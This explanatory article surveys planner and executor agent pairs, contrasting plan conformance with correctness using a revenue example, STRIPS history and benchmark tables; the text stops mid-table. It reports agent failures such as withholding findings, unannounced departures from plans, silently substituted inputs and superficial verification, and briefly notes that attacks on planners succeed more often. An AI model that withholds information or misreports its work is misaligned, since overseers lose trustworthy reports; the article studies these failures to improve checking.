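# Checking a planner agent and an executor agent against each other

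## What a planner and executor pair is, and how the two are checked

A planner and executor pair divides a task between two AI agents. The planner writes a plan of the steps the task needs, and the executor carries out those steps to produce the output. Developers compare the plan with the output to find errors. If the two are inconsistent, at least one of the agents has probably made a mistake.

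### Agents, contexts and plans

Both agents run on language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Artificial intelligence textbooks define an agent broadly, as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues keep that definition in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, but reserve the term "LLM-agent" for a language model that can call external tools, such as a flight search or a database query. Most current work uses *agent* in this narrower sense, to mean a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, usually with tools.

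A model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context, which is the text it receives, such as instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. Two agents can therefore run on the same model and do different jobs, because developers give them different instructions and material. For example, a planner may never receive the rows of the database, and an executor may receive one step of the plan but not the user's own words. This limits checking, because an agent is unlikely to notice that an output conflicts with a fact it doesn't have.

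The plan is usually a list of steps in ordinary language, though the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also describes plans written as graphs or executable code. Some planners also set acceptance criteria before the work begins, which are conditions an output must meet to pass.

Suppose a user asks a company's data system for last quarter's revenue per active customer. The planner writes three steps: find the revenue for the quarter, count the active customers, and divide the revenue by the count. The executor queries the database, finds revenue of $4.2 million and 50,000 accounts with the status "active", and returns $84. The division is right, but the plan doesn't define "active". If the user meant customers who bought something during the quarter, and there were only 35,000 of them, the answer should have been $120.

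### One cycle of work

The planner writes a plan from the request. The executor takes a step from the plan, chooses the tools for it and returns an output. A checker, which can be either agent, a third agent or an ordinary program, then compares the output with the plan. If the output passes, the system accepts it and goes on to the next step or delivers the result. If it fails, the executor can retry the step or the planner can write a new plan (replanning).

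In *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025), a task planner assigns a robot's next action, a task executor turns it into movements and a task checker verifies the result. If a household robot is told to heat a slice of pizza, for example, the plan may include opening the microwave, a step that fails if someone has left the microwave open. The checker reports the failure, and a replanning module receives a camera image, the instruction and the current plan. The module describes the scene, looks for the cause, works out a correction in free text and then rewrites the remaining actions. With a real robot arm, it replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials. The method assumes, however, that the original plan would have reached the goal if nothing in the room had changed and no action had failed, so it is not designed to correct a planner that misunderstood the instruction.

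Whether to retry or replan depends on what went wrong. Daneshi and colleagues built a travel-booking system that tries again when its booking agent fails to book anything. A booking that goes through but breaks the plan is harder to handle. If the agent chose a different item from the one planned, the system keeps the booking and plans the rest of the trip around it. If times clash, as when a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in, the system drops the latest booking and plans again. In the revenue example, a database timeout calls for a retry, while a database with no record of customer activity calls for a new plan.

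Retries need a limit. *RunAgent* (2026) describes a system that carries out written plans step by step. The system gives the executor a log of its earlier actions and errors before each new attempt. After a set number of failures, the system uses a plain language-model response instead so that the plan can finish. A completed run may therefore contain a step that never passed its tests.

Some systems fix the plan at the start and ignore what happens afterwards. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, call these open-loop systems. Closed-loop systems use feedback, but many use it only to choose the next action and never revise the plan. Sun and colleagues argue that this leaves any inaccuracy in the original plan uncorrected, even if each action looks sensible. Their system rewrites the whole remaining plan when an observation differs from the prediction.

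*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones helps. An executor wrote up to five actions at a time, with a short prediction of the outcome for most of them. It carried on until a program found that a prediction did not match what had happened, then discarded the remaining actions and planned again. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the average score over three models was 83.58 out of 100 for batches without the comparison and 88.56 with it. An executor that reconsidered after every action scored 88.81, so the comparison recovered nearly all that batching had lost. The batches with the comparison also used only 0.65 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process, weighted here by price) as that executor. A single agent wrote both the actions and the predictions in these experiments, and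 Zhu and colleagues point out that an outcome matching its prediction does not guarantee that the strategy was correct.

### Four directions of checking

A system can compare plan and output in several ways, and they differ mainly in what the checker has in its context.

**The planner inspects the output.** The planner has the user's request and the whole plan, so it is well placed to notice an answer to the wrong question. If the executor returned revenue for the full year, or a total where the user wanted a figure per customer, the planner could catch the mistake from the request alone, but an executor with only a single step in its context could not.

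In AdaPlanner, the planner prepares for this inspection by writing the plan as code and ending each sub-goal with a condition to test, for example that the robot is now holding the lettuce. If the condition fails, the model receives a report of the robot's location, the object in its hand and its last three interactions, and uses it to revise the plan. A planner that works from such reports depends on what they include. The figure of $84 alone doesn't show which accounts the executor counted. Even if the planner had the full query in its context, it would find no error if it had already taken "active" to mean an open account.

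**The executor questions the plan.** The executor has the data and the tools, so it may find two columns that could both mean "active", or refunds in a separate ledger that the plan doesn't mention. The planner could not have anticipated either problem because it wrote its three steps without opening a table.

Daneshi and colleagues describe the same gap in their travel example. The planner works from the traveller's location, destination and means of transport, while the booking agent may also have the total budget and the hotel's check-in time. They suggest letting the executing agent propose changes to the planner's picture of the task when it lacks something important. They present this as an opportunity for the field and do not report testing it.

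An executor also needs instructions that allow it to object. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tells its executor to "Follow the plan step by step" and leaves criticism of the plan to a separate verifier, which reads the plan before the executor starts. The verifier approves by default and asks for revision only if it finds a concrete defect that a different plan would fix. It has the task, the list of tools and the plan, but no results from the data. It would quite likely approve the revenue plan, because all three steps are executable.

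**Each agent works out the answer separately.** The planner runs its own queries, and a program compares the two results. If the planner counts buyers and gets $120 while the executor counts accounts and gets $84, the difference exposes the ambiguity even if nobody thought to look for it. Inspection catches a fault only if the checker recognises it, but comparing separate answers can also reveal a faulty query that looks reasonable.

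The difference between the numbers does not show which is right, or whether either is. The method also roughly doubles the work, and it needs answers that a program can compare, which is easy for a number and hard for a market analysis. For the two attempts to be separate, the planner must not have the executor's answer in its context. If the executor follows the planner's three steps, the choices in the plan affect both answers, so a separate attempt has to start from the user's request. Even then, both agents may count open accounts and agree on $84.

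**A third party tests the output against the planner's criteria.** The third party can be another agent or a program. Because it took no part in the work and applies criteria set before the output existed, it need not be swayed by a plausible explanation from the executor. A program can also run the same routine tests on every output without lapses, such as whether the date range covers exactly one quarter, whether the customer count is a whole number, and whether the revenue divided by the count gives the answer. An agent that reads the output for general sense may skip these tests.

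In *RunAgent*, a language model derives constraints from the task before execution starts. Each step must then run without programming errors and produce output that satisfies the relevant constraints before the system moves on. The third party will miss anything the criteria omit, so $84 passes if no criterion defines "active".

Criteria for single steps can also miss an error in how the steps fit together. *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study of checks built into an agent system, reports one question where every sub-answer was present, of the right type and grounded in evidence, but their combination was wrong. None of the system's checks could detect the error, and no version of the system answered the question correctly in any run.

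### Self-review, voting and debate

Developers also use language models to check language models in other ways, which are easy to confuse with a planner and executor pair.

In self-review, a single model is told to criticise and improve its own answer. It usually has no separate plan to compare the answer with, and its earlier reasoning is still in its context. The line between self-review and checking a planner and an executor against each other is not sharp. The plan verifier in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* takes its pattern of structured criticism from Self-Refine, a self-review method. It approves by default because earlier research had found that models asked to correct themselves flag too much. A planner and an executor that run on one model and share one context are also close to self-review.

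Voting gives the same task to several agents and takes the most common answer. If three of five agents return $84 and two return $120, the system reports $84. No agent has the job of stating what requirements a good answer must meet. When a planner and an executor each work out the answer separately and disagree, there is no majority, so their disagreement can only prompt further inquiry.

In debate, agents argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which case is stronger. A planner and an executor instead work on different parts of one job, and their checker compares the output with the plan.

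### From robot plans to language-model agents

The design is much older than language models. Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute were working on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that pushed boxes between rooms. Its planning program, STRIPS, used logical proof to find a sequence of actions that should reach a goal. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that when the robot carried out the sequence, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner had expected. Munson (1971) wrote in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot in a world its software cannot fully model has to monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

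Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described the program that did this, PLANEX1. It did not compare the whole state of the world with the planner's expectation, because an exact match is rare and most differences do not affect the plan. It tested a much smaller set of statements, the kernel: what must be true at a given point for the rest of the plan to work. The program computed the kernels backwards from the goal. For a plan of n actions, let Kₙ₊₁ be the statements that prove the task complete, Pᵢ the statements that prove action i possible, and Aᵢ the statements that action i makes true. Then

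Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ)

The kernel before an action contains whatever that action requires, plus whatever the later steps require that the action will not supply. At every step, PLANEX1 searched backward from the end of the plan for a kernel that held in its current model of the world. If the final kernel held, the task was complete. If an earlier one held, the robot carried out the action that followed it. If none held, PLANEX1 called STRIPS for a new plan.

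Fikes traced an anticipated run in which the robot must push three boxes together and its model of the rooms is wrong in several places. The robot bumps into a box missing from the model, adds it to the model and repeats the move by another route. It then finds two of the boxes already side by side, so PLANEX1 skips the step of pushing them together. When a door that should be open turns out to be closed, STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors, and the robot then returns to the last step of the original plan. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) lists three questions such a monitor must answer at every step: whether the plan has produced the expected results so far, which part of it remains, and whether that part is possible in the current state of the world.

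When PLANEX1 ran a plan, STRIPS had already proved that the remaining steps would complete the task if a kernel held and the actions had their described effects. Its successors mostly lack this guarantee, because a language model's plan in ordinary language comes with no such proof. As Fikes and Nilsson noted, PLANEX1's monitor took the robot's sensor readings as given and did not consider that a sensor might be wrong. Language-model systems have the same weakness, but the corresponding reading is often another agent's report of what it did. Daneshi and colleagues list mistakes in such reports among the central difficulties of the approach.

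Many language-model versions of this pair appeared in 2023. That May, LangChain, which makes software for building language-model applications, published *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023), which introduced a planner that writes a list of steps and an executor that works through them. The company's earlier agents had chosen one action at a time, and their prompts were growing as tasks became longer. The first version of the new design made one plan and never revisited it, and LangChain admitted that the claimed improvements were largely theoretical.

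*ReWOO* (2023) uses a planner to write steps with placeholders for evidence, workers to fill the placeholders with tool results, and a solver to compose the answer. Performance improved when the prompt told the solver to use the plans and evidence "with caution". The paper attributes the gain partly to the solver compensating for planner or worker failures, so even without an explicit checking step, the design benefited from a later agent that did not fully trust the earlier agents' output.

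*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the planner and executor structure "widely adopted". Developers can get it ready-made in CloudWeGo's *Plan-Execute Agent*, a software component with a planner, an executor and a replanner. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the structure for industrial maintenance. In one of the two arrangements it compares, a planner and a reviewer break an engineer's question into a graph of dependent steps, and an orchestrator passes the steps to specialist agents for sensor data, fault histories and work orders. This arrangement adapts ReWOO and adds a layer of verification.

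Software development has used this idea at the largest scale. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reported that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. According to Willison's (2026) summary, planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

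## Following the plan versus being right

A checker that compares an output with the plan measures conformance, which is whether the executor followed the plan. It does not measure correctness, which is whether the output gives the user what they needed. An output can have either property without the other.

Software engineers make the same distinction between verification, which tests a program against its specification, and validation, which tests it against its users' needs. A program can fully meet its specification and still be useless to its users if whoever wrote the specification misunderstood the job. Comparing an output with a plan is verification, with the plan as the specification. In a software project, however, the customer often reads and approves the specification before anyone writes code. A planner agent may write its plan from a single sentence, and the executor may finish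 the work before the user has looked at the plan.

### The revenue example in four cases

This example uses a smaller company than the earlier one, with revenue of 600,000 euros last quarter. It has 5,000 registered customers, of whom 3,000 were active, and this time everyone agrees on what "active" means. The user asks for revenue per active customer, so the right answer is 200 euros. The checker has the plan, the executor's queries and the result, and it always compares them without error.

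| Plan | What the executor does | Result in euros | Check | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide revenue by active customers | Follows the plan | 200 | Passes | Yes |
| Divide revenue by active customers | Takes the earlier quarter's revenue of 540,000 | 180 | Flags | No |
| Divide revenue by registered customers | Follows the plan | 120 | Passes | No |
| Divide revenue by registered customers | Counts active customers instead and doesn't mention it | 200 | Flags | Yes |

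When the plan is right, the check passes 200 and catches the executor's use of the wrong quarter. When the plan is wrong, the check passes the wrong answer, 120, because the executor counted exactly the customers the plan called for, and flags the correct answer, 200, because the executor counted different ones.

The flag on the corrected answer has some value. Suppose a later step of the plan multiplies the result by 5,000 registered customers to recover total revenue. With the executor's unannounced correction, that step produces a million euros, 400,000 too many. The executor was right about the customers, but it changed the meaning of a number that the rest of the plan relied on.

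Anyone who trusts an output because it passed is relying on an argument like this:

1. The checker found that the output matches the plan.
2. When the checker finds a match, the executor really did follow the plan.
3. An output that follows the plan gives the user what they need.
4. Therefore the output gives the user what they need.

The checker's report establishes premise 1. Premise 2 can fail if the checker is careless or the executor misreports what it did, but developers can strengthen it with better logs and tests. Premise 3 fails for the answer of 120. It is a claim about the plan and the user, so comparing the output with the plan, however carefully, gives no evidence for it. The reverse argument, that an output must be wrong because it doesn't match the plan, also fails because it assumes that only the plan leads to a right answer. The corrected answer of 200 is a counterexample.

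Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a planner writes a right plan for 80 tasks out of 100, and the executor follows whatever plan it receives 90% of the time. The check passes 72 outputs that follow right plans and 18 that follow wrong ones. It has usefully stopped 8 outputs in which the executor departed from a right plan, but 18 of the 90 that passed are still wrong. That is 20%, the same as the planner's own error rate. More generally, let p be the probability that the plan is right and f the probability that the executor follows it, and assume that f is the same for right and wrong plans and that following a right plan always gives a right output. The share of passed outputs that are wrong is then

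(1 − p)f / (pf + (1 − p)f) = 1 − p

Because f cancels out, only a better plan makes a pass more trustworthy. An executor that follows the plan more closely only reduces the number of flags.

### How closely agents follow their plans

Conformance is still worth checking because agents often depart from their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared the structure of the plan an agent declared with what the agent then did. With a general-purpose executor, only 22 to 45% of runs across three benchmarks kept the declared structure. The paper's remedy is a program that routes each task to an executor built for the declared type of plan, so that the structure holds by design. Choosing the right type of plan for a task remained an open problem, so a run could conform to its plan and still be wrong.

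Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, worked out a score for conformance and used it on 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that repairs bugs in software. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The score combines three fractions:

- Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that appear at all in the run.
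- Order compliance is the share of the planned phases that first appear in the right relative order.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does things outside the plan.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three measures, so a low value on any of them lowers it. In one run Liu and colleagues traced, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before looking through the code, and its patch failed to fix it. All four phases appeared, and three of them were in order. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, its score is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 1, or about 0.91. A run can therefore get nearly full marks for conformance without fixing the bug.

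When the plan is sound, following it is evidence of correctness. Across the whole set, compliance was higher on the bugs that agents fixed. This doesn't prove that following the plan caused the success, because agents may find it easier to follow the plan on easy bugs. But success rates also fell when Liu and colleagues removed the plan, and rose when they reminded the agent of it every five steps.

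A poor plan was worse than no plan. Leaving out a phase lowered success even for agents that usually skipped that phase. Adding sensible-looking phases, such as running the project's existing tests at the start, could also do harm when they didn't fit the way the model tended to work. On a harder set of bugs, average compliance fell by 13%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the standard plan was too general to guide the agents on those bugs. A checker that enforced compliance would hold the agents to a plan that no longer helped them much.

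### What a weak planner costs

PEAR, a benchmark by Dong and colleagues, gives the most direct measurements of how much depends on each agent. It contains 84 user tasks in four simulated settings: 14 in banking, 17 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel, and 33 in a workspace with email and a calendar. Dong and colleagues took the tasks from an earlier benchmark, AgentDojo, revised them, and removed some that never succeeded.

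The planner can inspect the state of the simulated environment but can't change it. It writes a plan that lists the steps, the tool and inputs for each step, the expected outcomes, and how to check them. The executor then calls the tools. Its prompt requires it to follow the steps "exactly in the given order", never skip one, and write "Pending" where data are missing. The planner's prompt forbids it from asking the user questions. Neither agent therefore has a good way to deal with an unclear request. The planner can't ask what "active" means, and the executor has no instruction to object if the planner guesses wrong.

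A program scores each task from the final answer and the final state of the environment. In one travel task, the user wants a room at a particular Paris hotel from 11 to 15 January 2025, but only if its rating is above 4. To score, the system must report the rating of 4.2 and book that hotel for those dates. The program does not use the plan, so the score, which Dong and colleagues call utility, measures correctness. They averaged the percentages for the four settings and ran each combination of models five times.

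They tested 23 pairs of models in all. For three families of models, the pairs include every combination of a stronger and a weaker model, which separates the effect of the planner from the effect of the executor:

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger in both roles | Weaker executor only | Weaker planner only | Weaker in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
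| Gemini-2.5-flash and Gemini-2.0-flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| Deepseek-R1 and Deepseek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner hurts performance more than a weak executor does. The GPT results strongly support this. Swapping in the weaker planner lowered the score by 21.5 points, while swapping in the weaker executor did not lower it. With GPT-5 as planner, the choice of executor made little difference. Utility was 68.1% with GPT-5 as executor, 69.4% with GPT-5-mini and 72.3% with GPT-5-nano.

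The other families give weaker support. In the Gemini family, using the weaker planner lowered the score by 30.6 points and using the weaker executor lowered it by 23.5, so both roles mattered a lot. Gemini-2.5-pro as planner scored 64.2% with itself as executor and 69.0% with Gemini-2.5-flash, but only 48.6% with Gemini-2.0-flash. The Deepseek models are too close together to show much. The five Claude pairs ranged from 77.4 to 84.9%, and none paired a weaker planner with a stronger executor. The finding rests mainly on two families and is clear-cut in only one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the difference between the roles is what matters here.

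The executor's instructions probably explain part of that difference. A capable executor could sometimes notice that a plan won't work and do something better, but not if its prompt requires it to follow the plan exactly. GPT-5-nano's plans produced lower utility when the stronger GPT-5-mini executed them (48.7%) than when GPT-5-nano did (57.7%). Perhaps the stronger model carried out bad plans more faithfully. But the Gemini pairs don't show the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from others.

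Dong and colleagues also varied memory, which here means a record of the earlier steps in the same task. They compared separate records for the two agents, one shared record, a record for the planner only, and no record. These runs allowed more rounds of planning and execution than the main experiment, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Giving the planner a record raised utility by 11 to 34 points in the nine pairs they tried. This makes sense for a system that replans as it goes, because a planner with no record of what the executor has done can't tell which parts of the plan have worked.

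They add in their summary that memory for the executor makes no difference. That is true of the GPT and Deepseek pairs, but not of Gemini-2.5-pro as planner with Gemini-2.5-flash as executor. Utility for that pair was 57.5% when only the planner had a memory, 67.6% when each agent had its own and 79.6% when they shared one.

Attacks aimed at the planner also generally succeeded more often than attacks aimed at the executor.

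### Which failures the comparison can reveal

A wrong plan is only one way that agents working together can fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. They identified 14 kinds of failure, a list known as MAST, and reported how often each occurred. The frequencies are shares of all labelled failures, not of all runs, and one run can contain several failures.

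The table below sorts the 14 kinds by what a checker would need in order to notice them. The sorting is an inference from the definitions, not a result of the study, and a few kinds could reasonably go in a different group. Shares are rounded.

| What the checker needs | Kinds of failure | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and the output | Breaking the task's requirements (11%), stopping too early (8%), drifting off the task (7%), ignoring another agent's input (under 1%) | 26% |
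| The plan and a record of the agents' actions | Repeating finished steps (17%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (14%), not recognising when to stop (10%), losing earlier parts of the conversation (3%), restarting the conversation (2%), stepping outside one's role (under 1%) | 47% |
| Something beyond the plan and the record | Failing to ask for clarification (12%), checking too little or not at all (7%), checking wrongly (7%), withholding information (2%) | 27% |

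About half of the failures concern how the agents worked, and many of these don't show in the output. An executor that queries the same table four times may still give a good answer. An executor that says it will use the last quarter and then queries the one before has contradicted its own reasoning, and the quickest way to notice is to read its queries. A checker that receives only the final figure has much less evidence of these failures.

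Comparing only the plan and the output can reveal at most the 26% in the top row, because planners make these mistakes too. If the planner drops one of the user's requirements, the executor can follow the plan completely and still violate that requirement, which is how 120 passes in the revenue example.

Failing to ask for clarification is the largest item in the bottom row. If the agent guesses what an unclear request means and the plan already contains the same guess, the output matches the plan. An executor can also match the plan while withholding information, for example by returning exactly the figure the plan called for without mentioning refunds it found in a separate ledger. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the related point that accidents can arise from the way components interact even when each one works as designed, so checking the components one by one can't replace checking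 the joint result.

The two kinds of faulty checking are failures of the checker, so running the same check again won't expose them. Cemri and colleagues found that many of the agents assigned to verify work did so superficially. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, the verifying agent for a chess program checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. A redesign that kept the work going until an agent acting as chief technology officer approved it raised ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 40.6%, though most of the tasks still failed.

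These frequencies are approximate. The MAST collection has since grown to 1,642 runs labelled by a language model, and *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of testing methods for multi-agent systems, found that judge models disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same final response and the correct answer. *MAESTRO* also found that wrong runs often finish without any hard error signal. The answer of 120 is an example, because every query and the division run without error.

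### Reviewing the plan before execution

A reviewer can catch a wrong plan by comparing it with the user's request before the executor starts. In the revenue example, the reviewer could notice that the user asked about active customers but the plan counts registered ones. The correction takes one sentence at that stage, and the executor has not yet run any queries or taken any action that is hard to undo.

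Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues tested such a review in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (NeurIPS 2025), using action sequences from TEACh, a dataset of simulated household tasks. A judge model reads the goal and the sequence, marks actions to remove, points out missing ones and explains each criticism. If the goal is to make coffee in a mug and the sequence includes picking up a potato, the judge marks that action for removal. A planner model then rewrites the sequence and returns it to the judge. The loop stops when the judge raises no further issues, or after five rounds.

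People had annotated 1,408 of the actions by hand, so Hariharan and colleagues could compare the judges' criticisms with theirs. They measured recall, the share of the real errors that the judge found, and precision, the share of its criticisms that were justified. A set of hand-written rules reached 22% recall and 71% precision. In a single pass, the four language models did far better:

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
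|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |

Repeating the cycle helped some judges more than others. Gemini 2.5's recall rose to between 84 and 89%, depending on which model did the rewriting, and its precision rose to at least 96%. DeepSeek-R1's recall stayed between 62 and 68%. It was almost never wrong when it criticised an action, but it still missed about a third of the errors.

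The loop had stopped for 62% of the sequences after one round, for 89% after two and for 96.5% after three. Hariharan and colleagues describe the 96.5% as plans "fixed", which claims too much. The loop stops when the judge has no more criticisms, and even the best pairing of judge and planner reached only 90% recall, so some of the accepted plans will have contained mistakes. The mathematical account has a similar gap. It assumes that each round removes at least a fraction δ of the errors that remain, on average, so that

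E(errors after round t + 1) ≤ (1 − δ) × E(errors after round t)

If δ stays above zero, the expected number of errors approaches zero. But errors that the judge can't recognise remain after every round, and once they are the only errors left, δ is zero.

The judges mostly missed errors that depended on distant parts of the sequence, such as picking up an object long before its use. In a plan for a data system, a similar error might be a customer list in the second step that leaves out closed accounts and ruins a calculation in the ninth. The judges also sometimes criticised sound preparation as redundant.

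Programs can take over part of the review. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models planning problems that needed between 2 and 30 actions. In most cases the models violated the preconditions of actions (what must be true before an action is possible) and failed to reach the goal. The most expensive prompting strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. Because violated preconditions were the most common type of failure, the paper recommends validators, programs that block any action whose preconditions don't hold. PLANEX1 ran a similar test for Shakey in 1971. However, a validator of this kind would not block dividing revenue by registered customers, because the database can do it.

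Reviewing a plan in advance also can't supply facts that nobody has looked up. AssetOpsBench, the benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by Patel and colleagues, compares two arrangements. One makes a plan, has a reviewer check it, and then executes it. Its best completion rate was 46%. The other has a supervising agent that calls specialist agents one at a time and uses their answers to decide what to do next. Its best rate was 65%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 65% to 38% when it had to plan first. The arrangements differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewer's value, but it shows that a reviewed plan can still perform badly.

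### An executor that can object

One AssetOpsBench task depends on information that only the executor can see. The user asks for the predicted energy consumption of a cooling unit, Chiller 9, in the week of 27 April 2020. A reasonable plan would be to fetch the unit's past consumption and then forecast the week. But the records show zero power from 20 to 25 April because the chiller wasn't running, so the right response is that the data are insufficient for a forecast. An executor that followed the plan to the end would return a forecast anyway, and checking it against the plan wouldn't catch the error.

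An executor that can object would report the missing data instead. Objecting also avoids the problem caused by the unannounced correction in the revenue example. If the executor reports that the plan counts registered customers although the user asked about active ones, the planner can revise the plan, including its later steps.

Patel and colleagues tested a modest version of this. Agents in their runs failed to ask for clarification around 10% of the time, so the researchers let the specialist agents ask the supervising agent questions at any point. The completion rate with Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59% to 66%. This is encouraging but limited evidence for planner and executor pairs, because it comes from one model and from a setup with a supervisor rather than one that plans everything first.

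Without prompting, models often don't object to a faulty plan. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) studied 900 runs and found that models tended to replace something missing with a plausible alternative. If a plan refers to a table called "active_customers" that doesn't exist, an executor might use "customers" instead and carry on. In *Testing the Planning Claims*, the models were told that some problems might be impossible, but they rarely recognised the impossible ones and wasted effort trying to solve them.

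The most careful experiment on flawed plans is in *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave models the same tasks with and without a workflow, a list of goals to work through in order. For each task, an outside model wrote a useful workflow and a plausible but misleading one, and a separate verifier checked both. The experiment also used partial and mixed workflows, which began well but then stopped or became misleading, respectively.

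Misleading workflows lowered the score in all 12 combinations of three recent models with four types of task. The damage ranged from 2.3 points to 43.3:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Information search | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −43.3 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −8.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −10.0 | −13.3 | −10.0 | −12.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | −40.0 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −2.3 |

In mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 76.7% of the problems on its own and 33.3% when given a misleading workflow. It could have solved most of these problems by ignoring the instructions, so lack of ability doesn't explain the drop. Scores outside tool use differ in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests 30 tasks per set. The smallest differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, though the overall direction is hard to explain by chance.

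Misleading steps usually did harm even after a good start, which matters for long plans. In 10 of the 12 combinations, models did worse with a workflow that turned misleading partway through than with one that stopped at the same point. They often kept following the instructions after the instructions had become unreliable. Wang and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy, not how often models objected, so the experiment doesn't show how often executors challenge bad plans, but it does show that any resistance these models had was often not enough.

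Wang and colleagues then tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to resist misleading workflows by pairing them with correct solutions to mathematics problems. The damage from misleading workflows fell from 20.0 points to 6.7, but good workflows, which had raised the model's score by 13.3 points before training, now lowered it by 3.3. Further training that rewarded only correct answers restored a gain of 6.7 points from good workflows, but the damage from misleading ones rose again to 16.7. On a simulated shopping task, the first stage of training cut a larger model's loss from misleading workflows from 9.8 points to 0.6, while its gain from good ones shrank from 10.4 to 2.8. Both models had partly learned to disregard workflows in general, whereas an executor needs to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

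## How the plan is turned into a check on the output

A step such as "count the active customers" tells the executor what to do but gives a checker almost nothing to test. Developers make plans testable in three main ways. The planner can write acceptance criteria before the work starts, inspect results that executors return in fixed fields, or predict the outcome so that the work stops if the actual outcome differs.

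### Criteria written before the work starts

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the tests along with the steps. The planner divides the task into subtasks and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, where arrows run from each subtask to the ones that need its result and never form a loop. Each subtask has an instruction and lists of its inputs and outputs. Every input and output keeps the same name throughout the plan, and executors return their outputs as JSON, a text format made of named fields.

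For the company with revenue of 600,000 euros and 3,000 active customers, the graph could have three subtasks. The first returns `revenue`, the second returns `active_customers`, and the third takes both and returns `revenue_per_customer`. The third executor doesn't have to search through text for the numbers it needs.

The planner then writes verification functions for each subtask, in Python or in plain language. Its prompt asks for tests of the output's form, its content and any edge cases, with one assertion in each piece of code. A Python function for the third subtask might be:

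```python
expected = inputs["revenue"] / inputs["active_customers"]
assert abs(outputs["revenue_per_customer"] - expected) < 0.01
```

This check passes any answer within a cent of the quotient, so 200 passes. But if the first executor took the earlier quarter's revenue of 540,000 euros, 180 also passes, because it equals 540,000 divided by 3,000. Only a check on the first subtask could catch that mistake.

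A plain-language function is an instruction to a judge, which is another agent with the same tools as the executor. For the second subtask it might be: "Confirm that the query counts only customers who placed an order between 1 July and 30 September, and counts each of them once." The judge receives the executor's input, the criterion and the output, but not the executor's reasoning. If the output is just the number 3,000, the judge has to write its own query to check it. The planner can avoid this by requiring the executor to output its query.

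If any function fails, the subtask fails. The executor then receives the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, for up to three attempts by default. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the old plan and a record of the failure and writes a new plan with new functions, and execution restarts from the beginning. The system allows up to five rounds of planning, so a subtask that appears in every plan could get 15 attempts, and each one is another chance for a wrong output to pass.

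The executor isn't given the user's overall task. This keeps its job small enough for a cheap model, but if the planner misread the request, the executor can't flag it. The wrong answer of 120 euros would still pass the check, because the planner that chose registered customers also wrote the criteria.

Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on five datasets: questions that draw on several news articles (MultiHopRAG), short Python functions (HumanEval), harder programming tasks (BigCodeBench-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). GPT-4.1 was the planner, and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini was the executor and judge. They compared VeriMAP with single agents that had the same tools, with a planner and executors that had no verifier, and with a team that had a generic verifier, a judge that compared each output with the subtask's instruction and had no separate criteria.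 The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Dataset | Single GPT-4o-mini | Single GPT-4.1 | No verifier | Generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 61.20 | 68.40 | 67.00 | 77.60 | 78.20 |
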